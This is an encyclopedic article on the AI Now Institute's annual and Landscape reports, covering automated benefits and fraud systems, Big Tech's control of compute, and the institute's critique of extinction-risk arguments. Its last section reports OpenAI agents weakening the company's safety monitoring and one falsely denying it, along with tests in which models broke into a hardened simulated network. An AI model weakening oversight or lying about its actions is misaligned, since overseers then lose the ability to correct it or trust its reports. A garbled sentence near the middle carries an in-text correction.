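# The AI Now Institute's Annual and Landscape Reports

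## The institute and its annual reports, 2016 to 2019

The AI Now Institute is a research institute in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, especially who gains and who loses power through it. It published annual reports from 2016 to 2019. These deal mostly with software already used in benefits offices, courts, schools and warehouses, and with who is accountable for the harm it causes. Two later strategy reports, the Landscape reports of 2023 and 2025, focus on the companies that build AI.

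### From a symposium to an institute

In July 2016 Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research group, co-chaired a symposium in New York called "AI Now". New York University and the Obama White House presented it jointly (NYU Law, *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*, 2016). According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop before the event opened to the public in the evening. Crawford told the audience that the underlying question was "who's going to benefit most from these systems", who gets to decide how they work, and who will face the risks.

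A second symposium followed in 2017 at the MIT Media Lab. In *AI Now 2017 Symposium*, Crawford and Whittaker (2017) still called the organisation an "Initiative". That November they launched it as an institute at New York University.

The two founders kept their posts at Google and Microsoft, and the title pages of the 2017 and 2018 reports list these affiliations beside the university's name. Despite this potential conflict of interest, *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) discussed Google's work on the Pentagon's drone surveillance programme and criticised a classroom system built on Microsoft's emotion-detection tools. Whittaker left Google in 2019. *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (Crawford and Whittaker, 2019) attributed her departure to alarm at where the industry was heading.

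The institute became independent of the university after 2021. Its executive directors are now Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who both co-wrote the 2019 report and later advised the Federal Trade Commission.

The annual reports mostly synthesise existing work. The 2016 report summarised what experts said at the symposium. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo et al., 2017) aimed to survey the recent scholarly literature, and the 2018 report drew heavily on court cases and investigative journalism. The reports' main purpose is to make recommendations, with ten each in 2017 and 2018 and twelve in 2019. The institute also did original research, but published most of it separately.

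AI Now's reports synthesise other people's work, and their handling of the numbers is uneven. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition product, to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Whittaker and colleagues gave the error rate as nearly 40 percent for non-white members and 5 percent for white ones. Those rates cannot be right, because Congress had roughly 100 non-white members, and a 40 percent error rate among them would mean about 40 false matches, more than the test produced in total. The ACLU had reported that nearly 40 percent of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20 percent of Congress. That is a real disparity, but far smaller than the eight-to-one ratio implied by Whittaker and colleagues' figures.

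### What "black box" rules out

The 2016 report covered the near-term effects of AI on inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics. It treated accountability mainly as a matter of letting outsiders examine AI systems. According to Boing Boing's *The AI Now Report* (2016), the recommendations included changing two American laws, on computer intrusion and digital copyright, to make clear that neither prevents independent audits of AI systems. The report also said in passing that the means to build AI were "expensive and limited to a handful of large actors".

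A year later, Campolo and colleagues made a much stronger demand. They wanted core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, to stop using "black box" automated decision systems. Automated decision systems are software that makes or steers decisions about people, such as who gets bail, benefits or a job.

AI Now uses "black box" for any system closed to outside testing, review and challenge, whatever its internal design, while computer scientists usually reserve the phrase for models too complex to follow. AI Now's recommendation therefore covers models that a vendor trained in advance and nobody has validated for the new task, systems licensed from outside companies, and formulas that an agency wrote for itself. At a minimum, agencies would have to open their systems to public auditing, testing and review, and hold them to standards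 of accountability. A neural network that nobody fully understands could apparently meet that minimum, but even a simple spreadsheet would fail if the agency kept it secret.

Two lawsuits show why the wide definition matters. In Houston, the school district bought software that used pupils' test data to help decide which teachers to promote or dismiss. Whittaker and colleagues report that no district employee could explain or reproduce the results, even though the district held all the underlying data. The vendor fought disclosure in court. The judge ruled that using the software this way could violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and the district settled and agreed to stop using it.

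*Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) describes how Idaho used a formula developed in-house, rather than by a vendor, to set the dollar value of services for adults with developmental disabilities. When many people's amounts dropped, the state told the ACLU that the formula was a trade secret. A court ordered its release and then found it unconstitutionally arbitrary. A rule that applied only to advanced machine learning would not have covered this formula.

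The 2017 recommendation does not specify who should do the auditing or what result should count as a pass. In 2018, AI Now proposed algorithmic impact assessments to try to address these omissions.

### The accountability gap

By 2018 the institute was calling the wider problem an "accountability gap" between those who build and profit from AI and those who bear its harms without redress. Whittaker and colleagues said its causes included missing regulation, weak governance inside companies and a highly concentrated industry.

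One of their cases is Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. A nurse had assessed her as needing 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 a state assessor using a new computer program cut this to 32 hours, with no explanation and no chance to discuss it. Hundreds of other people lost hours in the same way. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and eventually won, but by then people had gone without the care for a long time.

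To prevent this, the 2018 report recommended expanding the powers of the agencies that already oversee each sector, with the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as models. Whittaker and colleagues argued that a national AI safety body, or a general scheme of AI standards and certification, would struggle to gather the expertise each field needs. A benefits formula and a cancer-treatment tool may share some mathematics, but they fail in different ways and operate under different laws and institutions.

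The second choice fits a little awkwardly with the same report's use of self-driving cars as a prime example of the accountability gap. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed a pedestrian after the company had disabled its automatic braking, and the backup driver got the blame. This accountability gap existed even though road safety had a specialist federal regulator. AI Now could fairly answer that it wanted sector agencies to have more power, but the example still suggests that a lack of expertise was only part of the problem.

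The report also recommended that vendors waive trade secrecy when they sell to governments, and that companies protect whistleblowers and put ordinary employees on their boards.

### Michigan's fraud system

AI Now's most dramatic example of a failed automated decision system is the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. At the 2019 symposium, Crawford and Whittaker said that MiDAS was "wrong 93% of the time" and had falsely accused more than 40,000 residents. Both figures have a basis, but they come from different counts.

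MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, on cases that went back as far as 2007, Government Technology reported. The program automatically charged people with misrepresentation and demanded repayment, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. Class actions alleged that it relied on bad assumptions, for instance by accepting an employer's word that a worker had quit when the worker had been laid off.

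Averaging wages was another source of error. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage information in 72 percent of one batch of reversals. If a worker earned $6,000 in January and February, lost the job, and claimed benefits in March, spreading those wages evenly over the quarter would make it look as if the worker was drawing pay and benefits at the same time.

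The 93 percent figure comes from a first review in 2016, in which the state re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The State of Michigan's final review covered 62,784 unappealed fraud findings and separated those made by computer alone from those referred to staff. WKAR (2017), a Michigan public radio station, reported about 44,000 reversals and $20.8 million in refunds overall.

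| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Cases reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First review, computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Final review, computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 (85%) |
| Final review, computer then staff | 22,589 | about 9,800 (roughly 44%) |
| Final review, all cases | 62,784 | about 44,000 (70%) |

(The staff row is a subtraction from the state's published totals.)

So 85 percent is the better estimate of the unaided software's error rate. The figure of 40,000 is harder to defend as a count of residents, because reversals reach that number only when staff-handled cases are included, and one person could have several cases. At the state's average of about 1.4 cases per person, 44,000 reversals would mean more than 30,000 people. Even so, people faced penalties, garnished wages and lost tax refunds, and in July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 of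 them.

### Are human decisions any better?

One objection to all this is that human officials are also opaque and biased, and a caseworker's hunch leaves no code to inspect. AI Now did not deny this. Campolo and colleagues accepted that AI systems at their best can reduce people's conscious and unconscious biases. Richardson and colleagues report that Ritchie Eppink, the ACLU lawyer in the Idaho case, found that the automated decisions sometimes overcame the bias of human decision-makers and sometimes reinforced it, and that some people's benefits went up.

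The institute's main reply, made by Whittaker and colleagues, is that a single flawed system can harm a whole population, while a biased assessor harms the people on one caseload. Such a system can also remove the discretion of front-line workers who might have noticed the mistake.

In Michigan, findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone, which is rough evidence for AI Now's view. But 44 percent of them were still wrong, so adding a human plainly did not make the process sound. The comparison is also imperfect, because staff saw different cases and started from the computer's accusation. Settling the question would require caseworkers and software to judge the same files independently.

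The scale argument seems right to me-free observers of the Oregon case as well, where it takes a slightly different form.

(Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should be deleted. It should read: "The Oregon case gives the scale argument a slightly different form.")

When disability benefits there fell suddenly in 2017, lawyers discovered that the state had written a 30 percent cut in hours into its assessment tool, according to Richardson and colleagues. People had decided on the cut, but the software applied it to everyone at once and made it look like a measurement of need.

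Winning in court did not always help for long. After losing in court, Arkansas replaced its algorithm with a new assessment that made about 30 percent of the people on the programme ineligible, although neither the criteria nor their conditions had changed. Richardson and colleagues concluded that lawyers should judge success by changes in the agency and its programmes, not by what happens to one piece of software.

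### Affect recognition: from regulation to a ban

Affect recognition is software that claims to read emotion, personality or mental state from the face or body. In 2018 AI Now called for "stringent regulation" of it, with a high threshold for consent and a right for communities to refuse. The *2019 AI Now Report* said that regulators should ban it from important decisions, such as hiring, insurance pricing, pain assessment and school performance, and that companies should stop deploying it in the meantime.

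The case for a ban is largely scientific. Much of the software relies on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that a few basic emotions produce the same facial expressions in everyone. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but less than a third of the time. They also found that people scowl for other reasons, such as concentration, so a scowl is weak evidence of anger.

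Later work mostly supports them. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols found that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur together with their predicted expressions. But the same year, Alan Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to study 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of expression occur in similar social contexts around the world. Faces therefore carry information on average across millions of clips, but an employer judging one applicant needs something much more reliable.

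AI Now's 2019 report is inconsistent about the science behind affect recognition. The recommendation refers to its "contested scientific foundations", while the executive summary says the technique has no sound scientific basis. The first claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to justify keeping the software out of job interviews.

### Who builds the systems, and who works under them

In April 2019 West, Whittaker and Crawford published *Discriminating Systems*, a study of the AI workforce that reviewed more than 150 existing studies and reports. Women made up 18 percent of authors at leading AI conferences, 15 percent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 percent at Google. Black workers were 2.5 percent of Google's whole workforce. The study argues more broadly that discriminatory workplaces and biased products reinforce each other. The counts show a very homogeneous field, but they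 cannot establish this effect. To establish it, one would want evidence that differently composed teams build less biased systems.

The 2019 annual report extended accountability to the workplace. Its twelve demands include a right for workers to contest the software that manages them, such as systems that set warehouse productivity targets or cut gig workers' pay without warning. This is much the same right that Dobbs lacked in Arkansas, but here the institute looked to unions to enforce it. Other demands were a right for engineers to know what they are building, a moratorium on facial recognition in sensitive settings, and mandatory disclosure of AI's climate impact, reported separately from any offsets.

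At the 2019 symposium, Crawford and Whittaker supported the climate demand by citing research by Emma Strubell and colleagues. They said creating one language model can emit as much as 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, about the same as 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing. Strubell's estimate was for an unusual procedure in which a computer searches through many possible designs for a model, and it did not apply to typical training. The same researchers estimated that training BERT, a standard language model of the time, emitted about 1,400 pounds.

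In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated the carbon emissions from the search, which Google had run. They estimated 3.2 metric tons, and found that Strubell's figure of 284 was 88 times too high. Strubell's team had assumed less efficient hardware and data centres than Google used, and had not realised that the search used small stand-in models.

Google had an interest in the lower number, but it also had records that outsiders lacked, which is a decent argument for the disclosure AI Now wanted. Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training GPT-3, a much larger language model from 2020, had emitted about 552 tons, nearly twice the figure they had corrected.

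### After ChatGPT

AI Now's subject changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a general-purpose AI model, which can be put to many different uses, whereas MiDAS had one owner and one purpose. The same model may draft a benefits letter in one office and screen job applicants in another. A regulator that watches only hospitals or only schools sees a small part of what such a model does, so the sector-by-sector approach of 2018 is harder to rely on alone.

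These models also need a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud services used to train and run AI. Few companies can pay for it at the largest scale. The 2016 report mentioned that problem briefly, and in 2023 AI Now made it the centre of its work.

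## The argument against concentrated power

AI Now's two Landscape reports trace the harms described in its earlier work to a handful of technology companies holding too much economic and political power. In *Confronting Tech Power*, Kak and Myers West (2023) wrote that "there is no AI without Big Tech", by which they meant mainly Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Two years later, in *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) extended the argument to newer companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which they saw as dependent on the older ones.

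### The argument step by step

Building large-scale AI takes large amounts of data and compute, and a way to reach customers. A few firms control all three, so newcomers have to rent from them, accept their investment or sell themselves to them. The dominant firms turn their market power into political power and use it to weaken regulation. If this is right, rules for single products don't address the problem. A regulator could ensure that one chatbot is accurate and one hiring tool is fair, but the same companies would still decide what gets built and on what terms.

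The starting premise holds for general-purpose AI models but not for all the software AI Now has criticised. Idaho's benefits formula did not require a data centre, and a small vendor can sell a bad scoring system without help from Google. Brennan and colleagues reply that the incentives and failures are much the same in old and new systems. That may be so, but breaking up large companies would not have prevented the loss of care hours in Arkansas.

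Kak and Myers West describe three advantages that keep the big firms ahead. One is data. Companies that observe people's behaviour most widely can build better consumer products, and they buy other companies to observe more. Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to change how advertisers track people through its Chrome browser, would have restricted outside companies while leaving Google able to collect data directly. This privacy measure would have made Google stronger, which is why Kak and Myers West want regulators to stop handling privacy and competition separately.

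Big Tech companies also have an advantage in compute. Few companies run their own large data centres, so Kak and Myers West call AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The owners can also use their control against rivals, as in 2023, when Microsoft threatened to cut off customers' access to its Bing search data if they used it to build competing AI search tools.

The remaining advantage is geopolitical. Politicians have come to see these companies as strategic assets in a race with China, so restraining them looks like helping a rival.

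The evidence for the political step is mostly individual cases. Washington state, for example, passed a facial recognition law with Microsoft's support. The law required audits and consultation, while many campaigners had wanted to stop the police from using the technology. Cases like this show that the industry has influence, but not that its influence comes from concentration, since industries made up of many small firms also lobby successfully.

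### From chip-making machines to cloud services

The compute premise has the most detailed support. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) traces the AI hardware supply chain and finds a bottleneck at each step.

| Step | Dominant firms in 2023 | What held rivals back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-making machines | ASML (Netherlands) | No other firm could make the lithography equipment for the most advanced chips |
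| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | A new factory cost more than $20 billion |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Rivals were at least a year behind and lacked comparable software |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | The three had 65 percent of the market |

ASML's machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC uses them to make chips that other companies design, including Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. TSMC took roughly 70 to 80 percent of the revenue from the most advanced chips. Vipra and Myers West report that Samsung was also making 3-nanometre chips, "with varying success", so they slightly overstate TSMC's position when they call it the only company able to make them.

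Nvidia's position depends on software as well as hardware. Its CUDA platform lets programmers use graphics chips for general computing, and over the years developers have built many tools around it. A rival with an equally fast chip would still have to persuade developers to learn a new system and rewrite their code.

The cloud companies are at the end of the chain. They buy chips in bulk and rent them out. They also invest in AI labs, which then become their customers. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Google paid $300 million for a tenth of Anthropic, and Amazon later agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

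Vipra and Myers West think this arrangement also shapes research. They draw on the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a line of research succeeds because it suits existing hardware. Companies that have spent billions on data centres have good reason to favour methods that use the centres' full capacity.

The supply chain is concentrated, but Big Tech controls only the last step, and the firms along the chain compete with each other. Nvidia's control of chips, for example, weakened the largest cloud companies' control of computing power. Nvidia didn't want to depend on three huge customers, two of which were designing their own chips while the third planned to. So it gave early access to its H100s to CoreWeave, a small cloud company that had started out mining cryptocurrency, and invested $100 million in it. CoreWeave used its Nvidia chips as collateral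 to borrow $2.3 billion, and Microsoft ended up renting from CoreWeave.

### How an arms race turns into a subsidy

The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) is a collection of essays on how governments promote AI. It describes how officials who accept that their country is in a race look for ways to supply what AI needs, mainly chips, data centres and data. Only a few companies can provide these at scale, so public money tends to flow to them.

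The pilot of the American National AI Research Resource was meant to give academics the computing power that industry already had, but its design included a marketplace where AI companies donate resources. The researchers who use these resources become future customers for the companies. The essays also use the economist Daniela Gabor's term "de-risking state" for a government that creates a profitable market for investors while carrying most of the risk itself.

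The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered $52.7 billion for semiconductor research, manufacturing and training, plus a 25 percent tax credit. After it passed, TSMC announced a $40 billion investment in Arizona. Vipra and Myers West point out that such a subsidy can entrench the dominant manufacturer even while it spreads factories around the world, and TSMC would still have to send the Arizona chips to Taiwan for packaging.

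The CHIPS Act is a weaker example of AI rhetoric shaping policy. Congress passed it before ChatGPT came out, and the AI Now Institute acknowledges that AI was only one of several industries the law was supposed to help. The race with China has also cost some companies money. Kak and Myers West wrote that policymakers treat AI firms as assets to be "boosted by policy, and never restrained", but by then the United States had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China.

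India and Japan set up their own AI computing facilities to avoid relying on American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. The institute argues that a government that buys its own chips is still paying into a concentrated industry, only at the chip stage instead of the cloud stage.

### Why AI Now turned against audits

In 2017 AI Now wanted public agencies to open their systems to auditing. Six years later Kak and Myers West argued that audits should not be the main response to harmful AI.

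Nobody had agreed on what an audit should test or what counts as harm. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to be audited for "systemic risks", and the consulting firm Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods because the law specified none. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing companies, said she would never take on Facebook, because its harms were too varied for any audit to capture.

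Audits also leave much of the work to outsiders who have little money and depend on the company for access. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Audits usually measure how well a system works, when it may be more important to ask whether anyone should use it at all.

Kak and Myers West approve of some inspections, such as when Australia's competition regulator examined the travel site Trivago's algorithm to find out whether the company had broken a particular law. They also credit journalists and independent researchers with exposing many of the harms that AI Now writes about.

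This seems a good argument against vague or voluntary audits, but it doesn't remove the need for auditors. A ban on emotion recognition at work is a bright-line rule, meaning a flat prohibition with no case-by-case weighing, but somebody still has to check whether employers obey it. In Michigan, people had to review individual cases to establish how often the fraud software was wrong.

### Four narratives and a rigged bet

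*Artificial Power* came out in June 2025, when AI companies were raising and spending far more than they had in 2023. Brennan and colleagues begin with four narratives that they think make the industry's path look inevitable: AGI is coming soon, AI needs vast investment that governments must support, America has to beat China, and regulation blocks innovation.

AI Now describes the data-centre boom as "heads I win, tails you lose". If AI succeeds, cloud companies collect rent from everyone who uses it, including the labs that compete with them. They can also add AI features to software that businesses already depend on, and raise the price. If AI disappoints, they still own the data centres, and much of the loss falls on other people, such as local taxpayers whose governments gave up billions of dollars in tax exemptions to attract the data centres.

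The same authors call AI a bubble and say that companies are "desperately" seeking subsidies and government contracts to reduce their risk. It is hard to see why companies would be desperate if they could not lose. The public may well bear costs it never agreed to, but shareholders also have a great deal at stake.

The next part of the report is a record of harms, with five findings:

- AI's benefits are overstated and underproven.
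- AI products displace people who understand a problem, in fields such as education, healthcare and farming.
- They provide cover for budget cuts and distract from deeper economic problems.
- Productivity gains go to companies and not to workers.
- Governments and employers often use AI coercively, most clearly in immigration enforcement.

One example is MyCity, a New York City project that cost millions of dollars and, according to Brennan and colleagues, brought the public no tangible benefit. A record compiled to show harm can establish that these failures happen and that the people affected often have no way to contest them. But because nobody was collecting successes, we can't use the record to judge how common failures are by comparison.

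The report ends with a five-part roadmap for campaigners, which is to connect AI to people's living costs and working conditions, support worker organising, press for strict rules, bring together groups that work on separate issues, and promote kinds of innovation not centred on AI. Only one of the five parts is mainly about legislation. This follows from the report's argument, because asking legislators for better laws will not be enough if companies can turn market power into political power.

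### What AI Now would do instead

The strict rules in the roadmap go back to a framework that AI Now published in 2023 with two other advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and EPIC. According to Accountable Tech, they released it the day before a hacker convention where the public would test leading AI models, at the White House's urging. The AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* takes its name from the view that nobody should rely on AI companies' good intentions. It has three principles:

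1. Governments should start by vigorously enforcing the laws they already have.
2. New rules should be bold, clear and easy to administer.
3. Companies should have to prove, at every stage of an AI system's life, that it is not harmful.

The last of these would change the most. Regulators usually have to find a harm and then show who caused it. Kak and Myers West would move that burden to the company, as governments already do with medicines. But a drug's maker can test it for its stated use, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Proving that such a model is harmless in all of them may be impossible, so the effect of the proposal depends largely on how much proof the regulator demands. Large companies can also afford more lawyers and testers than small ones, so a heavy burden of proof could protect the firms that AI Now wants to weaken.

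Other proposals deal with market power directly. Kak and Myers West want limits on what data companies may collect, how they may use it and how long they may keep it. European law already has such limits, but it lets companies collect data that is "necessary", a word they have interpreted broadly. Kak and Myers West would replace that standard with outright prohibitions. They also want regulators to block more mergers. As evidence that blocking mergers works, Brennan and colleagues note that the chip designer Arm did well on its own after its planned merger with Nvidia fell through. Arm's success shows that it could survive alone, but not that the chip market became more competitive.

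The 2025 report relies heavily on antitrust cases. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google was a monopolist in search, and a ruling in April 2025 found that it had illegally kept its monopoly in advertising technology. The Justice Department sought to make Google sell Chrome and break up its advertising technology business. Brennan and colleagues treated these cases as proof that structural remedies had become realistic, but at the time the remedies were only requests. They also listed the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta among the "major legal wins", although the only rulings they cite are the two against Google.

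The Google hearings did provide evidence about how companies reach customers. OpenAI offered to buy Chrome, and the head of Perplexity, an AI search company, was also interested. Evidently, even companies with popular products of their own thought a browser was very valuable to own.

### How the premises held up

The idea that newcomers cannot join the leaders already looked doubtful when *Artificial Power* came out. The report lists six key players in the AI market: Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The last three were not part of Big Tech as Kak and Myers West defined it.

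OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI developers with cloud companies' money and computing power, as the argument predicts. But investing in a company does not always bring control of it. Amazon and Google have influence over Anthropic as suppliers and investors, while a trust elects most of its board. Power over Anthropic is therefore still concentrated, though in the trust rather than in the cloud companies.

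Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also challenge the argument about concentrated power. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, have given away capable ones. But Meta is part of Big Tech, and a business that downloads a large model still has to buy or rent chips to run it. Kak and Myers West had predicted that open projects would remain dependent on commercial computing power.

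Training methods have also become more efficient. Vipra and Myers West cite an OpenAI estimate that training a 2012 model took 44 times less compute in 2020 than it had originally. Savings like this help companies match an older model more than they help them build the best one, because the leading companies keep improving theirs.

At the frontier, compute matters as much as AI Now said. Vipra and Myers West report that in 2023 Amazon announced a $35 billion investment in data centres in Virginia alone, while national governments were putting hundreds of millions into computing for researchers and start-ups. The think tank CNAS (2026) found that the tightest limit on expansion was shifting from electricity for data centres to chip production. Even OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free computing capacity, according to Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*.

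The argument holds up better for compute than for models. A few firms control the means of building frontier AI, but they have not been able to stop others from building leading models or giving away good ones.

### Profits, hallucinations and benefits

Brennan and colleagues also made three claims about the technology itself. The boldest was that no profit-making uses of AI existed "or are even on the horizon". Their evidence was that OpenAI had lost $5 billion and Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion. But a lab can make money on its customers and still lose money overall, because it spends so much on training its next model. To support the claim, they needed the costs and revenue of particular products.

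They also called hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, an "intractable" problem. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a solution. Developers may never be able to guarantee that a model makes no mistakes, but they can train it to decline questions it is likely to get wrong, so they have some control over how often it guesses. If a company could reduce guessing but chose not to because customers prefer confident answers, that would arguably be a better case for regulation than the one Brennan and colleagues made.

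The claim that AI's benefits are overstated is too broad to be simply right or wrong. Brennan and colleagues apply it to everything from cancer cures to economic growth. AI has had clear successes in science. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AI Now's complaint about economic growth is partly about who benefits from it. Companies could keep most of the gains from AI even if those gains were very large, so answering the complaint would require evidence on wages and working conditions rather than impressive results in a laboratory or on a balance sheet.

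## The critique of existential risk and AI safety

AI Now distrusts both AI companies' promises and many of the warnings about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. These warnings usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. If such a system pursued goals that nobody intended, and could plan, hack and persuade better than humans, people might be unable to stop it.

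In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Whittaker, by then president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, was unimpressed. "Ghost stories are contagious," she told MIT Technology Review, in a remark that the news site OODA Loop picked up. AI Now's fullest statement of the case is the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of the 2025 Landscape report. Its authors and colleagues often make four claims together:

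- There is little evidence that AI could cause extinction.
- Talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does.
- It helps AI companies, by making their products seem powerful and inevitable.
- The field known as AI safety has replaced established safety engineering with weaker tests.

Each could be true without the others. Someone who thinks extinction quite likely could still agree that companies profit from the idea.

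### Is there evidence for extinction?

The AI Now Institute focuses on doubts about AGI. It cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. AGI also has no agreed definition. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it in a contract as AI that can make $100 billion in profits. The institute also sides with scholars who think that large models cannot create anything and only rework what people have made.

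In WIRED in November 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, distinguished real safety concerns from what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims" on its *Press* page.

The survey question was about whether bigger models would be enough to reach AGI. A researcher could doubt that and still expect AGI soon through a new technique. A system also would not need every human ability to be dangerous. One that was superb at hacking could do a great deal of damage even if it were bad at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

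The idea that models only rework human material looks less plausible now. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, described a test in which two OpenAI models attacked its hardest simulated company network. The testers had hardened the network and had not deliberately built in a way to break into it. Both models compromised it without help in every completed run, and had to do original security research to succeed. The newer model's median cost was $168. However, the network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

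That result concerns ability, and a model that can break into a network may have no tendency to do so uninstructed. OpenAI's own record is better evidence of tendencies. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. Days later, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied it. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

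AI Now's researchers blame AI companies. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist there, told The New York Times that the companies were responsible for failing to follow standard cybersecurity protocols. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf said that "AI only does what we tell it to do" and that agents that carried out cyberattacks had been doing what their makers built them to do, in insecure test environments.

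They may well be right about who is to blame, but an agent that a company cannot control can still be dangerous even if the company is entirely at fault. Khlaaf also conceded that people "might not be precise" in specifying an agent's task. This is very close to safety researchers' starting concern that a capable system will pursue what its makers specified when they wanted something else.

None of these incidents came close to causing human extinction, and there is no track record from which to calculate its probability. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports one Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. The estimate is a personal judgement, and other informed people put the figure far lower.

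Still, AI Now's demand for evidence fits poorly with its own principle that companies should have to prove their systems harmless. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and they take possible failures seriously before any crash occurs. By that standard, lack of proof is a good reason to doubt the 10 percent estimate, but not to treat the risk as zero.

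### Do the warnings distract people?

In November 2023, Kak and Myers West argued in The Atlantic that the debate about AI was taking place "in a cocoon". While politicians worried about losing control of AI, algorithms were already helping to deny people healthcare and keep them in custody. The Landscape chapter adds that the focus on existential risk has reduced policy to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down. Outside the institute, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes a similar complaint about data centres and AI in war.

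Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concerns.

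Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned them much more overall. Public opinion outside the study seems consistent with this. Three years after the extinction statement, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) still described the American backlash against AI as mostly about jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

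This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make people worry less about other things. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants could say they were very worried about everything, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, for example, concentrated on the most advanced models and gave little time to the kind of software that cut Tammy Dobbs's care in Arkansas. It's hard to know whether this diverted attention from present harms, since there might have been no summit without the fear of extinction. Finding out would require tracking funding and legislation to see whether work on present harms shrank as work on extinction grew.

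### Who gains from fear of AI?

According to the AI Now Institute, extinction warnings benefit AI companies by advertising how powerful AI is, which attracts customers and investors, and by strengthening the arms-race case for helping American companies. The warnings could have these effects even if the people giving them are completely sincere.

The chapter cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative that failed to meet its own goals. The episode shows that fear can increase government spending, although the fear then was of Japan rather than of the machines themselves.

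The argument intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A slowdown can benefit the company that is ahead, and Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public while boasting of a $30 trillion market.

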